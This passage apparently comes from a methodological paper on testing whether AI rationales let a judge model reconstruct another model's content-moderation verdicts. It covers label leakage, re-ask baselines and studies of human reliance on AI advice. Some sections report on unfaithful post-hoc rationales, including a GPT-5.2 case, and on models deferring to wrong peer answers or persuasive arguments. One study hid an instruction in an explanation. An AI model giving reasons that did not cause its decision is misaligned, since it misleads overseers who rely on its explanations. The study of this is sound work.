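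Real options are seldom equally likely. Take the platform that can remove a post, put a warning on it or leave it up, and suppose the judge would have removed the post in 100 disagreement cases. The producing model put a warning on 80 of these posts and left 20 up. A judge that always replaces "remove" with "warn" scores 80% on these cases without reading anything, compared with the 50% expected if the two remaining options were equally likely.

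To find a baseline, researchers can group the disagreement cases by the judge's independent verdict and count how often the producing model gave the most common verdict in each group. The sum of these counts, divided by the total number of disagreement cases, is the best score a judge could get by always replacing each of its own verdicts with the same alternative. With two options this score is always 100%, because a judge that inverts its own verdict matches the producing model in every disagreement case.

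More options also make failures easier to interpret. If there are only two, a judge that fails on a disagreement case has always kept its independent verdict. A third option lets researchers separate those failures from cases where the judge moved partway, to an option that neither model chose.

### The argument step by step

The case for counting only disagreements rests on a short chain of reasoning, and each step needs something to be true of the experiment:

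1. *Without the rationale, the judge would have named its independent verdict.* This assumes that the judge has no better guess about the producing model than its own opinion, and that it would give the same opinion twice. The novelist's post breaks the first assumption, because the judge already knew that the producing model was lenient.
2. *On a disagreement case, that answer would have been wrong.* This follows from the way the researchers built the set, as long as they recorded the verdict that the rationale actually accompanies. If they took the verdict from one run of the producing model and the rationale from another, the rationale might defend the opposite verdict.
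3. *So if the reconstruction is right, something changed the judge's answer.* This needs no further assumption if the first two steps hold.
4. *The rationale made the change.* This assumes that nothing else relevant differs between the two requests. The question itself has to differ, and a blind forecast shows how often the new question is enough to change the answer.
5. *The rationale changed the answer by conveying which verdict the producing model gave.* This assumes that the judge didn't switch simply because it expected a disagreement. The loss rate tests this, because a judge that switches for that reason will also switch on agreement cases.

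The conclusion applies to the set of cases as a whole, not to each success. In the example, a few of the 130 recoveries may be lucky switches that the judge could have made with any rationale. The evidence that rationales conveyed verdicts is that the judge switched on 65% of one set but only 2% of the other.

A rationale that ends "so I removed the post" satisfies all five steps, even if its reasons are worthless. The recovery rate also isn't evidence of how much the rationales conveyed on the other 1,800 posts, because step 2 holds only in the disagreement set and the judge could have named the verdict on the other posts without a rationale.

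A low recovery rate doesn't establish that the rationales were uninformative. The judge may correctly infer what the producing model decided but answer with its own verdict instead. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tries to prevent this in a related task with a prompt that tells the predictor to forecast another AI's behaviour, not to answer the question itself, and that the AI's reasoning may differ from its own view. That wording is safe for a batch containing both agreement and disagreement cases, because it doesn't reveal whether the two verdicts differ.

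## Studies of AI advice that count only initial disagreements

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have scored initial disagreements separately since at least 2020. In a typical experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees an AI system's answer, and then answers again. Researchers call this a *judge-advisor* design, in which the "judge" is the person who decides, not a language model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, people answered before they saw the advice.

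The person's first answer corresponds to the judge's independent verdict, and the AI's answer corresponds to the producing model's verdict. Some experiments also show the person an explanation, which corresponds to the rationale. But the person still sees the AI's answer, while a judge reconstructing a verdict sees only the rationale.

### Measures of reliance

In an invented example, a moderator reviews 200 posts, choosing between "violates" and "does not" before and after seeing an AI's answer. Her first answer matches the AI's on 150 posts, and she keeps all 150 of those answers. On the other 50, she does the following:

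| Who was right at first | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept her own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| The moderator | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 21 | 29 | 50 |

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used five measures that apply to data of this kind:

- *Agreement fraction* = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers. Here it is (150 + 21) ÷ 200, or 85.5%.
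- *Switch fraction* = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements. Here it is 21 ÷ 50, or 42%.
- *Accuracy with initial disagreement* = correct final answers among the initial disagreements ÷ initial disagreements. Here it is (15 + 14) ÷ 50, or 58%.
- *Relative AI reliance* = switches to the AI's answer when only the AI was right ÷ disagreements in which only the AI was right. Here it is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%.
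- *Relative self-reliance* = own answers kept when only the person was right ÷ disagreements in which only the person was right. Here it is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%.

The switch fraction has the same form as the recovery rate. The agreement fraction has the same form and the same weakness as the judge's accuracy over all cases. If the moderator had ignored the advice, her agreement fraction would still have been 75%.

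When there are more than two options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. Those cases count towards the switch fraction but not towards either relative measure.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) restates their scheme, which leaves out cases where a person's first answer matches the advice because researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept to their own judgment. For the same reason, He and colleagues limit their measures of appropriate reliance to disagreements. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer given that it differs from their own.

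In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group saw only the AI's prediction, another also saw how likely the AI was to be right, and a third saw a chart of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. The groups differed significantly in the switch fraction (p = 0.028), which counts only initial disagreements, but not in the agreement fraction (p = 0.537). The agreement fraction also includes answers that matched from the start, which probably diluted the effect.

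The restriction also leaves fewer cases to analyse, which cost one advice study its statistical power.

### What explanations changed

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, people who saw the AI's confidence switched more often than the other two groups. The charts made no significant difference, but only nine people saw them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Their main experiment, with 72 people, also found that confidence scores increased switching, especially when the AI was more than 80% confident. Final accuracy did not improve. People seldom disagreed with the AI when it was confident, so the extra switching affected few cases. When the AI was unsure, people's own answers were no better than the AI's.

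A study by He and colleagues used a larger sample of 249 people, who answered multiple-choice logic questions with four options. There were two sets of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each set. For about half of the participants, the researchers highlighted the phrases that had most influenced the AI's answer. On average, participants switched to the AI's answer in 45.3% of disagreements, and the highlights had no significant effect on switching or accuracy.

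Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, did find an effect. In their study, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. The AI's prediction was correct for 11 of the 15 students. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw how much each fact about the student counted towards the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or written text.

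When the AI disagreed with them, people switched 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of the disagreements where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. The researchers report N = 3,544 for this comparison, but also for a test on all decisions. The test statistic for this comparison suggests there were roughly 2,000 disagreements. They also treated the decisions as independent, although each person made many, so the evidence for the gap is weaker than it appears.

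Compared with no explanation, written text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9. Highlights had no significant effect. These are odds ratios, so if 30% of people switched without an explanation, multiplying the odds by 6.5 would raise that to about 74%. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 21.7 for text. The researchers ran the text and bar-chart groups in a later round with a different AI system, which may account for part of the difference.

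The text explanations seem to have made some people switch without helping them judge the advice. Among people with no experience of AI, those who saw these explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong.

### Whether the loss rate can be ignored

In a judge-advisor experiment, the loss rate corresponds to how often people abandon an answer after the AI agrees with it. Spillner and colleagues report that this happened in 0.68% of cases, but do not make clear whether that is a share of all decisions or only of those where the AI agreed. If it is a share of all decisions, the loss rate would be about 1.5%.

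Other researchers have assumed that people never change an answer the AI agrees with. When Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI prediction that matched their own, the program automatically recorded it as the final answer, so nobody could switch. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in the mathematical model in *Beyond AI advice*.

Raees and Papangelis describe one scheme, the "dominance view" of Cabitza and colleagues, that classifies initial agreements as well as disagreements. If the person and the AI are both right at first and the person then switches to a wrong answer, the case counts as "detrimental under-reliance", which is close to a lost case in reconstruction. If both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the case counts as "detrimental reliance". But the person might have kept that answer without any advice, so the label doesn't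 show whether the advice influenced them. Only two of the 22 studies used this view.

A low loss rate among people is a poor reason to expect a low one from a model judge, because people can see when their first answer matches the AI's, while the judge has to infer the verdict from the rationale. It may get the verdict wrong, as with the post insulting the referee.

People also pay less attention to explanations when the AI agrees with them. Spillner and colleagues found that people took about half as long over their second answer when the AI agreed with their first. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation. Everyone who saw it had already given the same answer as the AI, and 87% did not follow the instruction. A language model processes the whole rationale whether or not it agrees, so a misleading passage has more opportunity to change its answer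 than a person's.

The evidence from models is mixed. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma never changed its visible answer when the advice agreed with it, but the prompt stated the advice outright. The models Yang and colleagues tested often abandoned correct answers when asked to reconsider them without new information. A model judge's loss rate therefore has to be measured. Even a loss rate of 0.68% would lower the normalised gain by about six percentage points if the two models disagreed on 10% of cases.

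### How often people switch, and on which cases

The switch fraction does not show whether people switch to the AI's answer in the right cases. In one study, He and colleagues gave some participants a tutorial between the two sets of questions, showing them which of their answers were wrong and why. Among the 37 who had underestimated their score on the first set, the switch fraction barely changed, from 47% to 48%, but the accuracy of their final answers in cases of initial disagreement fell from 68% to 44%. Some of that fall was probably a return to normal after a lucky first set, because people who do unusually well are more likely to have underestimated their score.

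Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, mixes two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, and they may be bad at telling when it is more likely to be right than they are. The definition can therefore give contradictory diagnoses. People who do worse with advice than the AI does alone seem to rely on it too little, yet they may lose most of their points by accepting wrong advice.

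To separate the two problems, they compare a person's score with two benchmarks. Both are scores that an imaginary decision-maker would get by making the best possible use of the case and the two answers. For the first benchmark, the decision-maker can follow the AI as often as is best, while for the second it must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The difference between the benchmarks is the *reliance loss*, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The difference between the second benchmark and the person's score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from switching on the wrong cases.

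The moderator's 50 disagreements illustrate the calculation if we assume, for simplicity, that the ideal decision-maker always knows who is right. It would get all 50 right. If it had to switch exactly 21 times, it would switch only when the AI was right and would get 41 right. The moderator got 29, so she lost 9 cases by switching too rarely and 12 by switching on the wrong posts. She would have got 30 right by following the AI every time. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues also divide both losses by the most that the ideal decision-maker could gain over always following the better of the person and the AI.

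A reanalysis of an experiment with questions from a law-school admission test showed that people had followed the AI more often than was best, but that this had lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A study of fake hotel reviews turned out to be a poor test of whether people and AI do better together, because the AI was so much more accurate that people's own answers added almost nothing.

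In reconstruction, comparing the recovery rate with the loss rate likewise shows whether a judge switches on the right cases or just switches often.

### People's attachment to their first answer

Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer independently and, if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing either answer. They simulated the procedure using ten existing datasets, which covered tasks such as skin-cancer diagnosis and fake-video detection and contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

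Their analysis of the disagreements helps explain why switch fractions are low:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advice and switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 20% |
| Tiebreakers who independently gave the AI's answer | 71% | 53% |

The tiebreakers, who had not seen the AI's answer, gave it far more often than people who saw it after answering differently. People evidently tend to keep an answer once they have committed to it, so a low switch fraction may reflect this attachment more than weak advice. For a model judge, running the reconstruction in a new conversation should remove much of this effect.

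The tiebreakers' answers also show that the same model has to give both the independent verdict and the reconstruction. If researchers use one judge to find the disagreement set and another to read the rationales, the second judge might have agreed with the producing model on many of those cases from the start, as the tiebreakers did. The rationales would then get credit for verdicts the second judge could have reached without them.

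### Adopting an answer and naming it

Advice studies measure whether a person adopts the AI's answer, while in reconstruction the judge model has to say what another model concluded. Suppose a moderator thinks the post about the bus should stay up, then sees that the AI chose "violates" and why. She understands the reasoning but doesn't change her mind. An advice study would count this as a failure to switch, even though she could easily say that the AI had decided "violates".

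Whether people adopt an answer also depends on their opinion of the AI. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with help from two AI systems. They chose the cases so that each system was right half the time, but one diagnosed dengue far too often, and participants knew dengue was very rare in Europe. Relative AI reliance was 0.12 with that system and 0.55 with the other. People seem to have noticed the pattern and stopped following that system's advice, even when it was right. A judge model given each case in a new conversation cannot learn such a pattern.

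People may also be readier to switch in one direction than in the other. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) found that people's reliance on the AI in a skin-cancer screening task varied with their initial decision. The researchers attribute this to the seriousness of the task. Something similar could happen when a judge names another model's verdict, so it is worth reporting the recovery rate separately for verdicts of "violates" and "does not".

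The switch fractions of 40% to 50% in these studies do not predict a judge's recovery rate, because adopting an answer is very different from naming it. Success also means something different in the two tasks. Someone taking advice should reject wrong answers, so relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance should both be close to 100%. A judge should name the producing model's verdict even when that verdict is wrong. A judge that always did so would have a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%.

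Splitting the disagreements by which model was right can still be useful if the cases have true labels. A judge that only infers the verdict from the rationale should recover right and wrong verdicts about equally often, provided the rationales are equally clear. If it recovers the right ones much more often, it may be deciding the case again itself, or deferring to arguments it finds convincing, instead of reporting what the other model concluded.

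## What a recovered verdict does and does not show

Suppose the judge's independent verdict on the post about the bus was "does not", and after reading the rationale it correctly reports that the producing model chose "violates". The case counts as a recovery. It may seem to support three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- The text of the rationale changed the judge's answer.
- The judge relied on the reasons in the text, and not on a statement of the verdict.
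- Those reasons determined the producing model's verdict.

One recovery establishes none of these, and each needs different evidence.

### Did the text change the answer?

Asking the judge again and taking a blind forecast can show whether the judge might have answered "violates" without the rationale. Neither comparison includes an explanation, so they can't show whether the judge is affected by seeing any explanation at all. To test that, researchers can replace the rationale with text of similar length that gives no specific reasons, such as "I considered the policy and the post carefully and chose the verdict that fits them best."

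Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, used a control of this kind. They had 14 models judge answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. Each judge saw the same answer alone and with various explanations. With a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they called "definitely incorrect" without one. With generic text instead, they accepted 10%. If judges behaved the same way in verdict reconstruction, a recovery rate of 38% would have to be compared with 10%, not zero.

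An explanation borrowed from another case is a worse baseline. When Cai and colleagues attached explanations written for other questions in the same field, all 14 judges became more inclined to reject answers, and rejected correct ones 30.7 percentage points more often. The judges may have taken the poor fit as a sign that the answer was wrong. In verdict reconstruction, a borrowed rationale would also point to the verdict on the post it was written for.

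### Label leakage

Even if a rationale changed the judge's answer, its reasons may have played no part, because rationales often state or plainly imply the verdict. This is called *label leakage*, and it can occur whether the reasons are good or bad. *RORA* (2024), which proposes a way to evaluate rationales despite leakage, describes it as restating or paraphrasing the label.

Hase and colleagues used two datasets to estimate how often explanations written by people leak the answer. In CoS-E, people explained the answers to multiple-choice questions that require common sense. In e-SNLI, they explained why one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers gave a small language model, T5, only the explanation, and counted a leak whenever it predicted the answer correctly. By this measure, about 85% of the CoS-E explanations and about 97% of the e-SNLI explanations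 leaked the answer. A current model explaining a policy decision may leak more or less often.

Three of the researchers checked the measure by predicting answers themselves from 600 explanations, some written by people and some by a model. They could name the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had marked as not leaking it, and failed on 45 of the 386 that T5 had marked as leaking it. Many explanations that pass the automatic test therefore reveal the answer to a person.

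The measure also counts good reasons as leaks. A rationale whose full text is "The word is on the list of banned slurs, and a personal story is neither journalism nor education" never mentions a verdict, but anyone can infer "violates" from it without seeing the post. A rationale ought to contain reasons like these. Hase and colleagues do not think leakage makes an explanation bad, and people in their study rated leaking explanations somewhat higher than the others.

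Excluding every leaking case therefore leaves few cases for estimating the recovery rate. For example, if 97% of rationales leak, a disagreement set of 200 cases shrinks to 6, and one more recovery would raise the rate by 17 percentage points. Even if 85% leak, only 30 cases remain.

The remaining cases would also be unusual, because a rationale that gives no clue to the verdict is often vague or mistaken. For one of the models Hase and colleagues tested, the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the simulator. One human explanation counted as not leaking was for a question about when people buy more products. The answer was "economic boom", but the explanation was just "being able to use", one of the wrong options.

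Hiding the names of the options does not prevent leakage either. Poché and colleagues tested simulators with labels such as "surgeon" and "dentist" replaced by "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator has to learn from the examples and explanations which label is which, and without them it should do no better than chance. The researchers added a deliberately uninformative method called *classes-as-concepts*, which explains each prediction by naming the class. If the task model labels a text "surgeon", the explanation is the concept "surgeon".

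An explanation that names the classes adds nothing when the simulator can see the real labels. When the labels are anonymous, the simulator can use it to work out that Class_0 means "surgeon" and go back to classifying the texts itself. Classes-as-concepts outscored every other concept method under anonymous labels, although it contains no information about how the task model works. Poché and colleagues note that removing the class names from explanations would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms could also give the classes away. They recommend including a baseline like classes-as-concepts to check whether a test rewards this leakage.

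In verdict reconstruction, the equivalent baseline is a rationale that consists only of "I chose 'violates'." A judge that reads it should recover almost every verdict. A producing model can therefore achieve the highest possible recovery rate without giving any reasons.

### Controls for a stated verdict

Researchers can keep the leaking cases and change what the judge sees:

| Control | What the judge reads about the post | What the result can reveal |
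|---|---|---|
| Mask the conclusion | The policy, the post and the rationale, without any sentence that states the verdict | Whether the judge needed the statement |
| Show only the verdict | The policy, the post and "I chose 'violates'" | How far a bare verdict changes the judge's own opinion |
| Show only the rationale | The rationale, without the policy or the post | Whether the rationale gives the verdict away by itself |
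| Alter the decisive fact | The policy, the post and a masked rationale in which the word is *not* on the list | Whether the judge's answer depends on that reason |

The most direct control is to mask the verdict stated in each rationale. In a hypothetical disagreement set of 200 cases, the judge recovers 130 verdicts (65%) from the full rationales and 96 (48%) after the researchers remove the conclusions. The stated verdicts account for the 17-point difference. The masked rationales may still imply the verdict, and the control is meant to find where they do so through their reasons.

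Finding every statement of the verdict is difficult. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for leaked answers in the reasoning that models write before answering. For mathematics problems, the researchers used a set of rules to search for the correct answer in typical phrases, and 46.8% of the matches were answers in the box that conventionally marks a final result. For multiple-choice questions, where leaks take more varied forms, they used a language model to detect them. They checked both methods against sentences they had labelled by hand. Moderation rationales probably resemble the multiple-choice case, since "removal is warranted" and "this crosses the line" reveal a verdict as clearly as "violates" does.

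Masking can also damage the text. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) inserted true but irrelevant statements into coherent reasoning, and nearly all the judges they tested became more likely to call the answer wrong. If a masked rationale reads badly, the recovery rate may fall for that reason alone. Removing a harmless sentence from a second copy of each rationale would show how much the editing itself affects the rate.

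Hase and colleagues tested for leaks by showing only the rationale. If the judge recovers the verdict this way, the result is ambiguous, because the rationale may have stated the verdict or given clear reasons for it. A failure is more informative if the judge succeeds once it also has the policy and the post. Suppose the rationale reads, "The case turns on the word in the second line, which appears in the annex." Without the policy, the judge cannot know whether the annex lists banned or permitted words. If it recovers the verdict only when it has the policy, it must have combined the rationale with the case.

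Changing the decisive fact in a rationale tests whether the judge uses that particular reason. If the edited rationale says the word is not on the list and the judge's reconstructed verdict changes from "violates" to "does not", the judge was using that reason. A stricter test reverses the reason but keeps the conclusion "so the post violates the policy". A judge that still answers "violates" is giving the stated verdict more weight than the reason. *RORA* detects the words in a rationale that are likely to leak the label, creates versions with similar edits, and trains an evaluator whose predictions do not depend on those words. This keeps every case but requires training a model, whereas verdict reconstruction needs only prompts.

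### Understanding and deference

A judge model can name the producing model's verdict without adopting it. But the rationale may change the judge's own verdict, which the judge then reports as the producing model's. In that case, the recovery rate measures how persuasive the rationales are.

A judge can understand a rationale without being persuaded by it. Suppose the producing model wrote that posts about public transport attract complaints and have no place on the platform. A judge that understands this will answer "violates" even if it finds the reason unconvincing, while a judge that changes its verdict only when persuaded will stay with "does not".

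Researchers can distinguish understanding a rationale from deferring to it by also asking the judge, in a new conversation, what the right verdict is given the rationale. If the judge still answers "does not" but reports that the producing model chose "violates", it understood the rationale without deferring to it. If it answers "violates" to both questions, it may have understood the rationale and agreed with it, or it may have just adopted the conclusion.

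Recent experiments on deference, which have mostly measured the model's own opinion, show that a model may adopt an answer without seeing any reasons for it. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer questions, then showed them the bare answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. The latter figure ranged from 18.4% for Gemma-2-9B to 95.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Unanimous correct peers had a weaker effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. The researchers suggest that a bare answer may create doubt without helping a model solve a question it had failed, though those questions were probably also harder.

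Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, came closest to the controls in the table. They showed GPT-4o a fixed wrong answer from its peers and varied the text that came with it:

| Text accompanying the wrong answer | How often GPT-4o adopted it |
|---|---|
| None, only the answer | 64.4% |
| An assertion that the answer is right | 64.8% |
| General reasoning that does not help solve the question | 78.2% |
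| Plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% |

The bare answer accounted for most of the effect. Reasoning about the question added 22.6 percentage points, but general reasoning that did not help solve it added 13.8, more than half as much. Hao and colleagues caution that the texts also differed in length and other surface features, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of the reasons. GPT-4o is an old model, and two newer ones responded differently.

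Adding reasons does not always make an answer more persuasive. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) added a user's wrong opinion to a small set of probability problems. The wrong answer alone lowered the models' accuracy by 11% relative to their usual score, and the same answer with an invented justification lowered it by 7%. A mistaken solution written by another model lowered it by 34%. Part of that larger drop may come from the answer rather than the reasoning, because the model-written solutions could end in different wrong answers from the ones the researchers chose. Still, a rationale in a model's natural style may sway another model more than one written for an experiment, and verdict reconstruction always uses rationales in that style.

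Cai and colleagues tested whether explanations help a judge tell right answers from wrong ones or just make it more likely to accept both. On average, plain explanations lowered the rejection rate from 42.4% to 29.7% for wrong answers and from 23.3% to 12.6% for right answers. A signal detection analysis, which measures a judge's ability to distinguish right from wrong answers separately from its general readiness to accept them, found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in the ability to distinguish. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, worked no better on average than plain explanations.

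Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a set of easy questions that the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time, these explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. A judge with a firm independent verdict may therefore still fail to keep its own opinion separate from the producing model's.

More capable judges may make better use of reasoning. Tu and colleagues compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were right. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 57.8% to 88.0%, but lowered the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 43.0% to 18.8%, apparently because Claude found errors in the reasoning. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had written the reasoning, every judge became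 more likely to accept wrong answers.

Models sometimes defer to a source because of how it is described. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models received conflicting advice from a person and another language model. When they changed their answer, their odds of moving towards the person's advice were 14 times as high if the prompt called the person an expert rather than a friend. Describing the producing model as an expert moderator in a reconstruction request could cause similar deference, so a neutral description is safer.

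Whether deference is a fault depends on the judge's job. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a model deciding legal cases should be open to persuasion, but should not decide for whichever side has the better advocate. In verdict reconstruction, the judge has no case to decide, so its opinion of the arguments should make no difference. Researchers could test for deference by having several models write rationales of varying quality for the same verdict. If all the rationales make the verdict equally clear, but the judge recovers it more often from the more convincing ones, the judge is probably deferring.

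### Did the reasons determine the verdict?

Even if the controls confirm that the judge understood the reasons and inferred "violates" from them, the rationale may still be unfaithful. The producing model may have reacted to the slur alone and then searched the policy for a justification. Because it knew its verdict when it wrote the rationale, it could pick reasons that supported that verdict, and the judge needs only such reasons to reach the same one.

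Writing the explanation after the answer can make the answer easier to recover. Hase and colleagues trained one model to write explanations from the question and its own answer, and a comparable model to write them from the question alone. On e-SNLI, the simulator predicted the first model's answers 99.97% of the time and the second's 93.7%. On the common-sense questions, the figures were 92.3% and 81.1%. A model that is given its own answer can tailor the explanation to that answer, regardless of how it reached it.

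Tapwal and colleagues use the term *rationalisation bias* for giving plausible reasons that did not cause a decision. When they swapped the source labels in an experiment, the judges' verdicts and explanations both shifted towards the labels. They then had judges write notes with quotations from the source, locked the notes, and allowed only those notes to count in the scoring. This made both verdicts and explanations less sensitive to the labels. Writing the notes first helps because a model cannot fit them to a verdict it has not yet stated, although it may already be leaning towards one.

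To test whether a reason mattered, researchers have to change the case, for example to a newspaper report containing the same slur, and rerun the model that gave the reason. Mayne and colleagues give an example in which GPT-5.2 failed such a test. It had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A judge could easily have recovered the original verdict from that explanation, but would have learned the wrong rule from it.

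An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret. If the post about the bus also contained a threat, the producing model might have had two reasons to remove it, each sufficient on its own. Deleting the slur would then leave the verdict at "violates", even though the slur had been one of the reasons. The researchers should therefore remove every other ground for the verdict from the altered case, or alter the grounds together as well as one at a time.

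A different control changes who wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues repeated their prediction test after replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The predictors already knew that answer, so an explanation could not help just by leaking it. The results, averaged over the top three models in each family, are normalised gains:

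| Model family | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations | Advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks, but acknowledge that part of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning. However, the Gemma models still had a small advantage even though they did not reason before answering.

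An outsider's explanation kept between 88% and 95% of the gain, although its author knew nothing about the first model except its answer. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on knowing how that model had decided. The models' own explanations may still be true, because two models that give the same answer may often do so for the same reasons, and then the outsider's explanation would describe both correctly. The swap cannot show whether the models share reasons or only ways of justifying their answers.

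Swapping the producing model's rationale for an outsider's would probably reveal even less on the original case. Any competent rationale for "violates" points to "violates", so a judge should recover the verdict about equally well from either one. On altered cases, the two rationales can lead to different predictions. For example, if the producing model's rationale mentions only the list and the outsider's mentions only that the word insults its target, their predictions differ for a post that quotes the word in a dictionary entry. The producing model's verdict on that post is evidence about which reason it was using.

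## Unstable verdicts that look like recoveries

The judge's independent verdict is a single answer, and the judge may answer the same request differently another time. Suppose that, if asked many times about the post on the bus, the judge would answer "violates" 70% of the time and "does not" the other 30%. The producing model chose "violates", so the judge usually agrees with it. But if the one recorded answer happens to be "does not", the post enters the disagreement set. If the judge then reads the rationale and answers "violates", the method counts a recovery, although the judge had a 70% chance of giving that answer without any rationale.

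This is an example of *regression to the mean*. If researchers select cases because a noisy measurement came out extreme, a second measurement will on average be less extreme, even if nothing has changed. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two versions of Llama, each of which answered 2,000 exam questions ten times. Among questions that the old version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. This is partly because scores near the bottom have little room to fall and scores near the top have little room to rise. The disagreement set is an extreme case because the judge's recorded answer is a mismatch on every item, so a new answer can only stay the same or improve.

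### The re-ask rate

The *re-ask rate*, r0, is the share of the disagreement set on which the judge matches the producing model when merely asked again, without a rationale. Let p be the chance that the judge matches the producing model's recorded verdict on a given case. The chance that it disagrees is then 1 − p. If the second answer doesn't depend on the first, the chance that it disagrees once and then matches is p(1 − p). Writing E[ ] for the average over all cases gives the disagreement rate and the re-ask rate:

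d = E[1 − p]

r0 = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

If the judge always gives the same answer to the same case, every p is 0 or 1 and r0 is zero. A modest number of uncertain cases can make it large. In an invented set of 1,000 posts, the judge matches the producing model 98% of the time on 800 clear posts and half the time on 200 toss-ups:

| Kind of post | Number | Expected disagreements | Expected matches when asked again |
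|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (p = 0.98) | 800 | 16 | 15.7 |
| Toss-up (p = 0.5) | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 116 | 65.7 |

The disagreement rate is 11.6%, and the re-ask rate is 65.7 ÷ 116, or about 57%. The judge was not shown any rationales here, but a researcher who saw a recovery rate of 57% might conclude that they were fairly informative. The judge's usual verdict matches the producing model's on every post in this set that isn't a toss-up. All 116 disagreements come from toss-ups or from rare slips on clear posts.

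### Why the noise cancels over all cases

Asking the judge again also moves some cases out of agreement. The chance that the judge agrees first and then disagrees is also p(1 − p), so the expected number of cases is the same in each direction. In the invented set, about 66 posts move into agreement and about 66 move out, and expected accuracy stays at 88.4%. This holds only if the model, settings and prompt are the same both times.

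Within the disagreement set nothing cancels, because the cases that move the other way all started in the agreement set.

Now suppose that in the running example of 2,000 posts, the judge matches the producing model on 50 of the 200 disagreements when asked again, a re-ask rate of 25%. About 50 of the 1,800 agreements should then become disagreements. The results with rationales can be compared with this baseline:

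| | Correct when asked again | Correct with the rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement set (200) | 50 | 130 | +80 |
| Agreement set (1,800) | 1,750 | 1,764 | +14 |
| All posts (2,000) | 1,800 | 1,894 | +94 |

The rationales' effect on the disagreement set is therefore 65% − 25%, or 40 percentage points. Unless the rationales also turned some matches into mismatches, 50 of the 130 recoveries would have happened without them. The overall gain of 94 posts, or 4.7 points, needs no correction.

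The correction also applies to the 36 lost posts. Asking the judge again without rationales would have lost about 50, so the rationales seem to have made its verdicts on the agreement set more stable, although some rationales may still have misled it.

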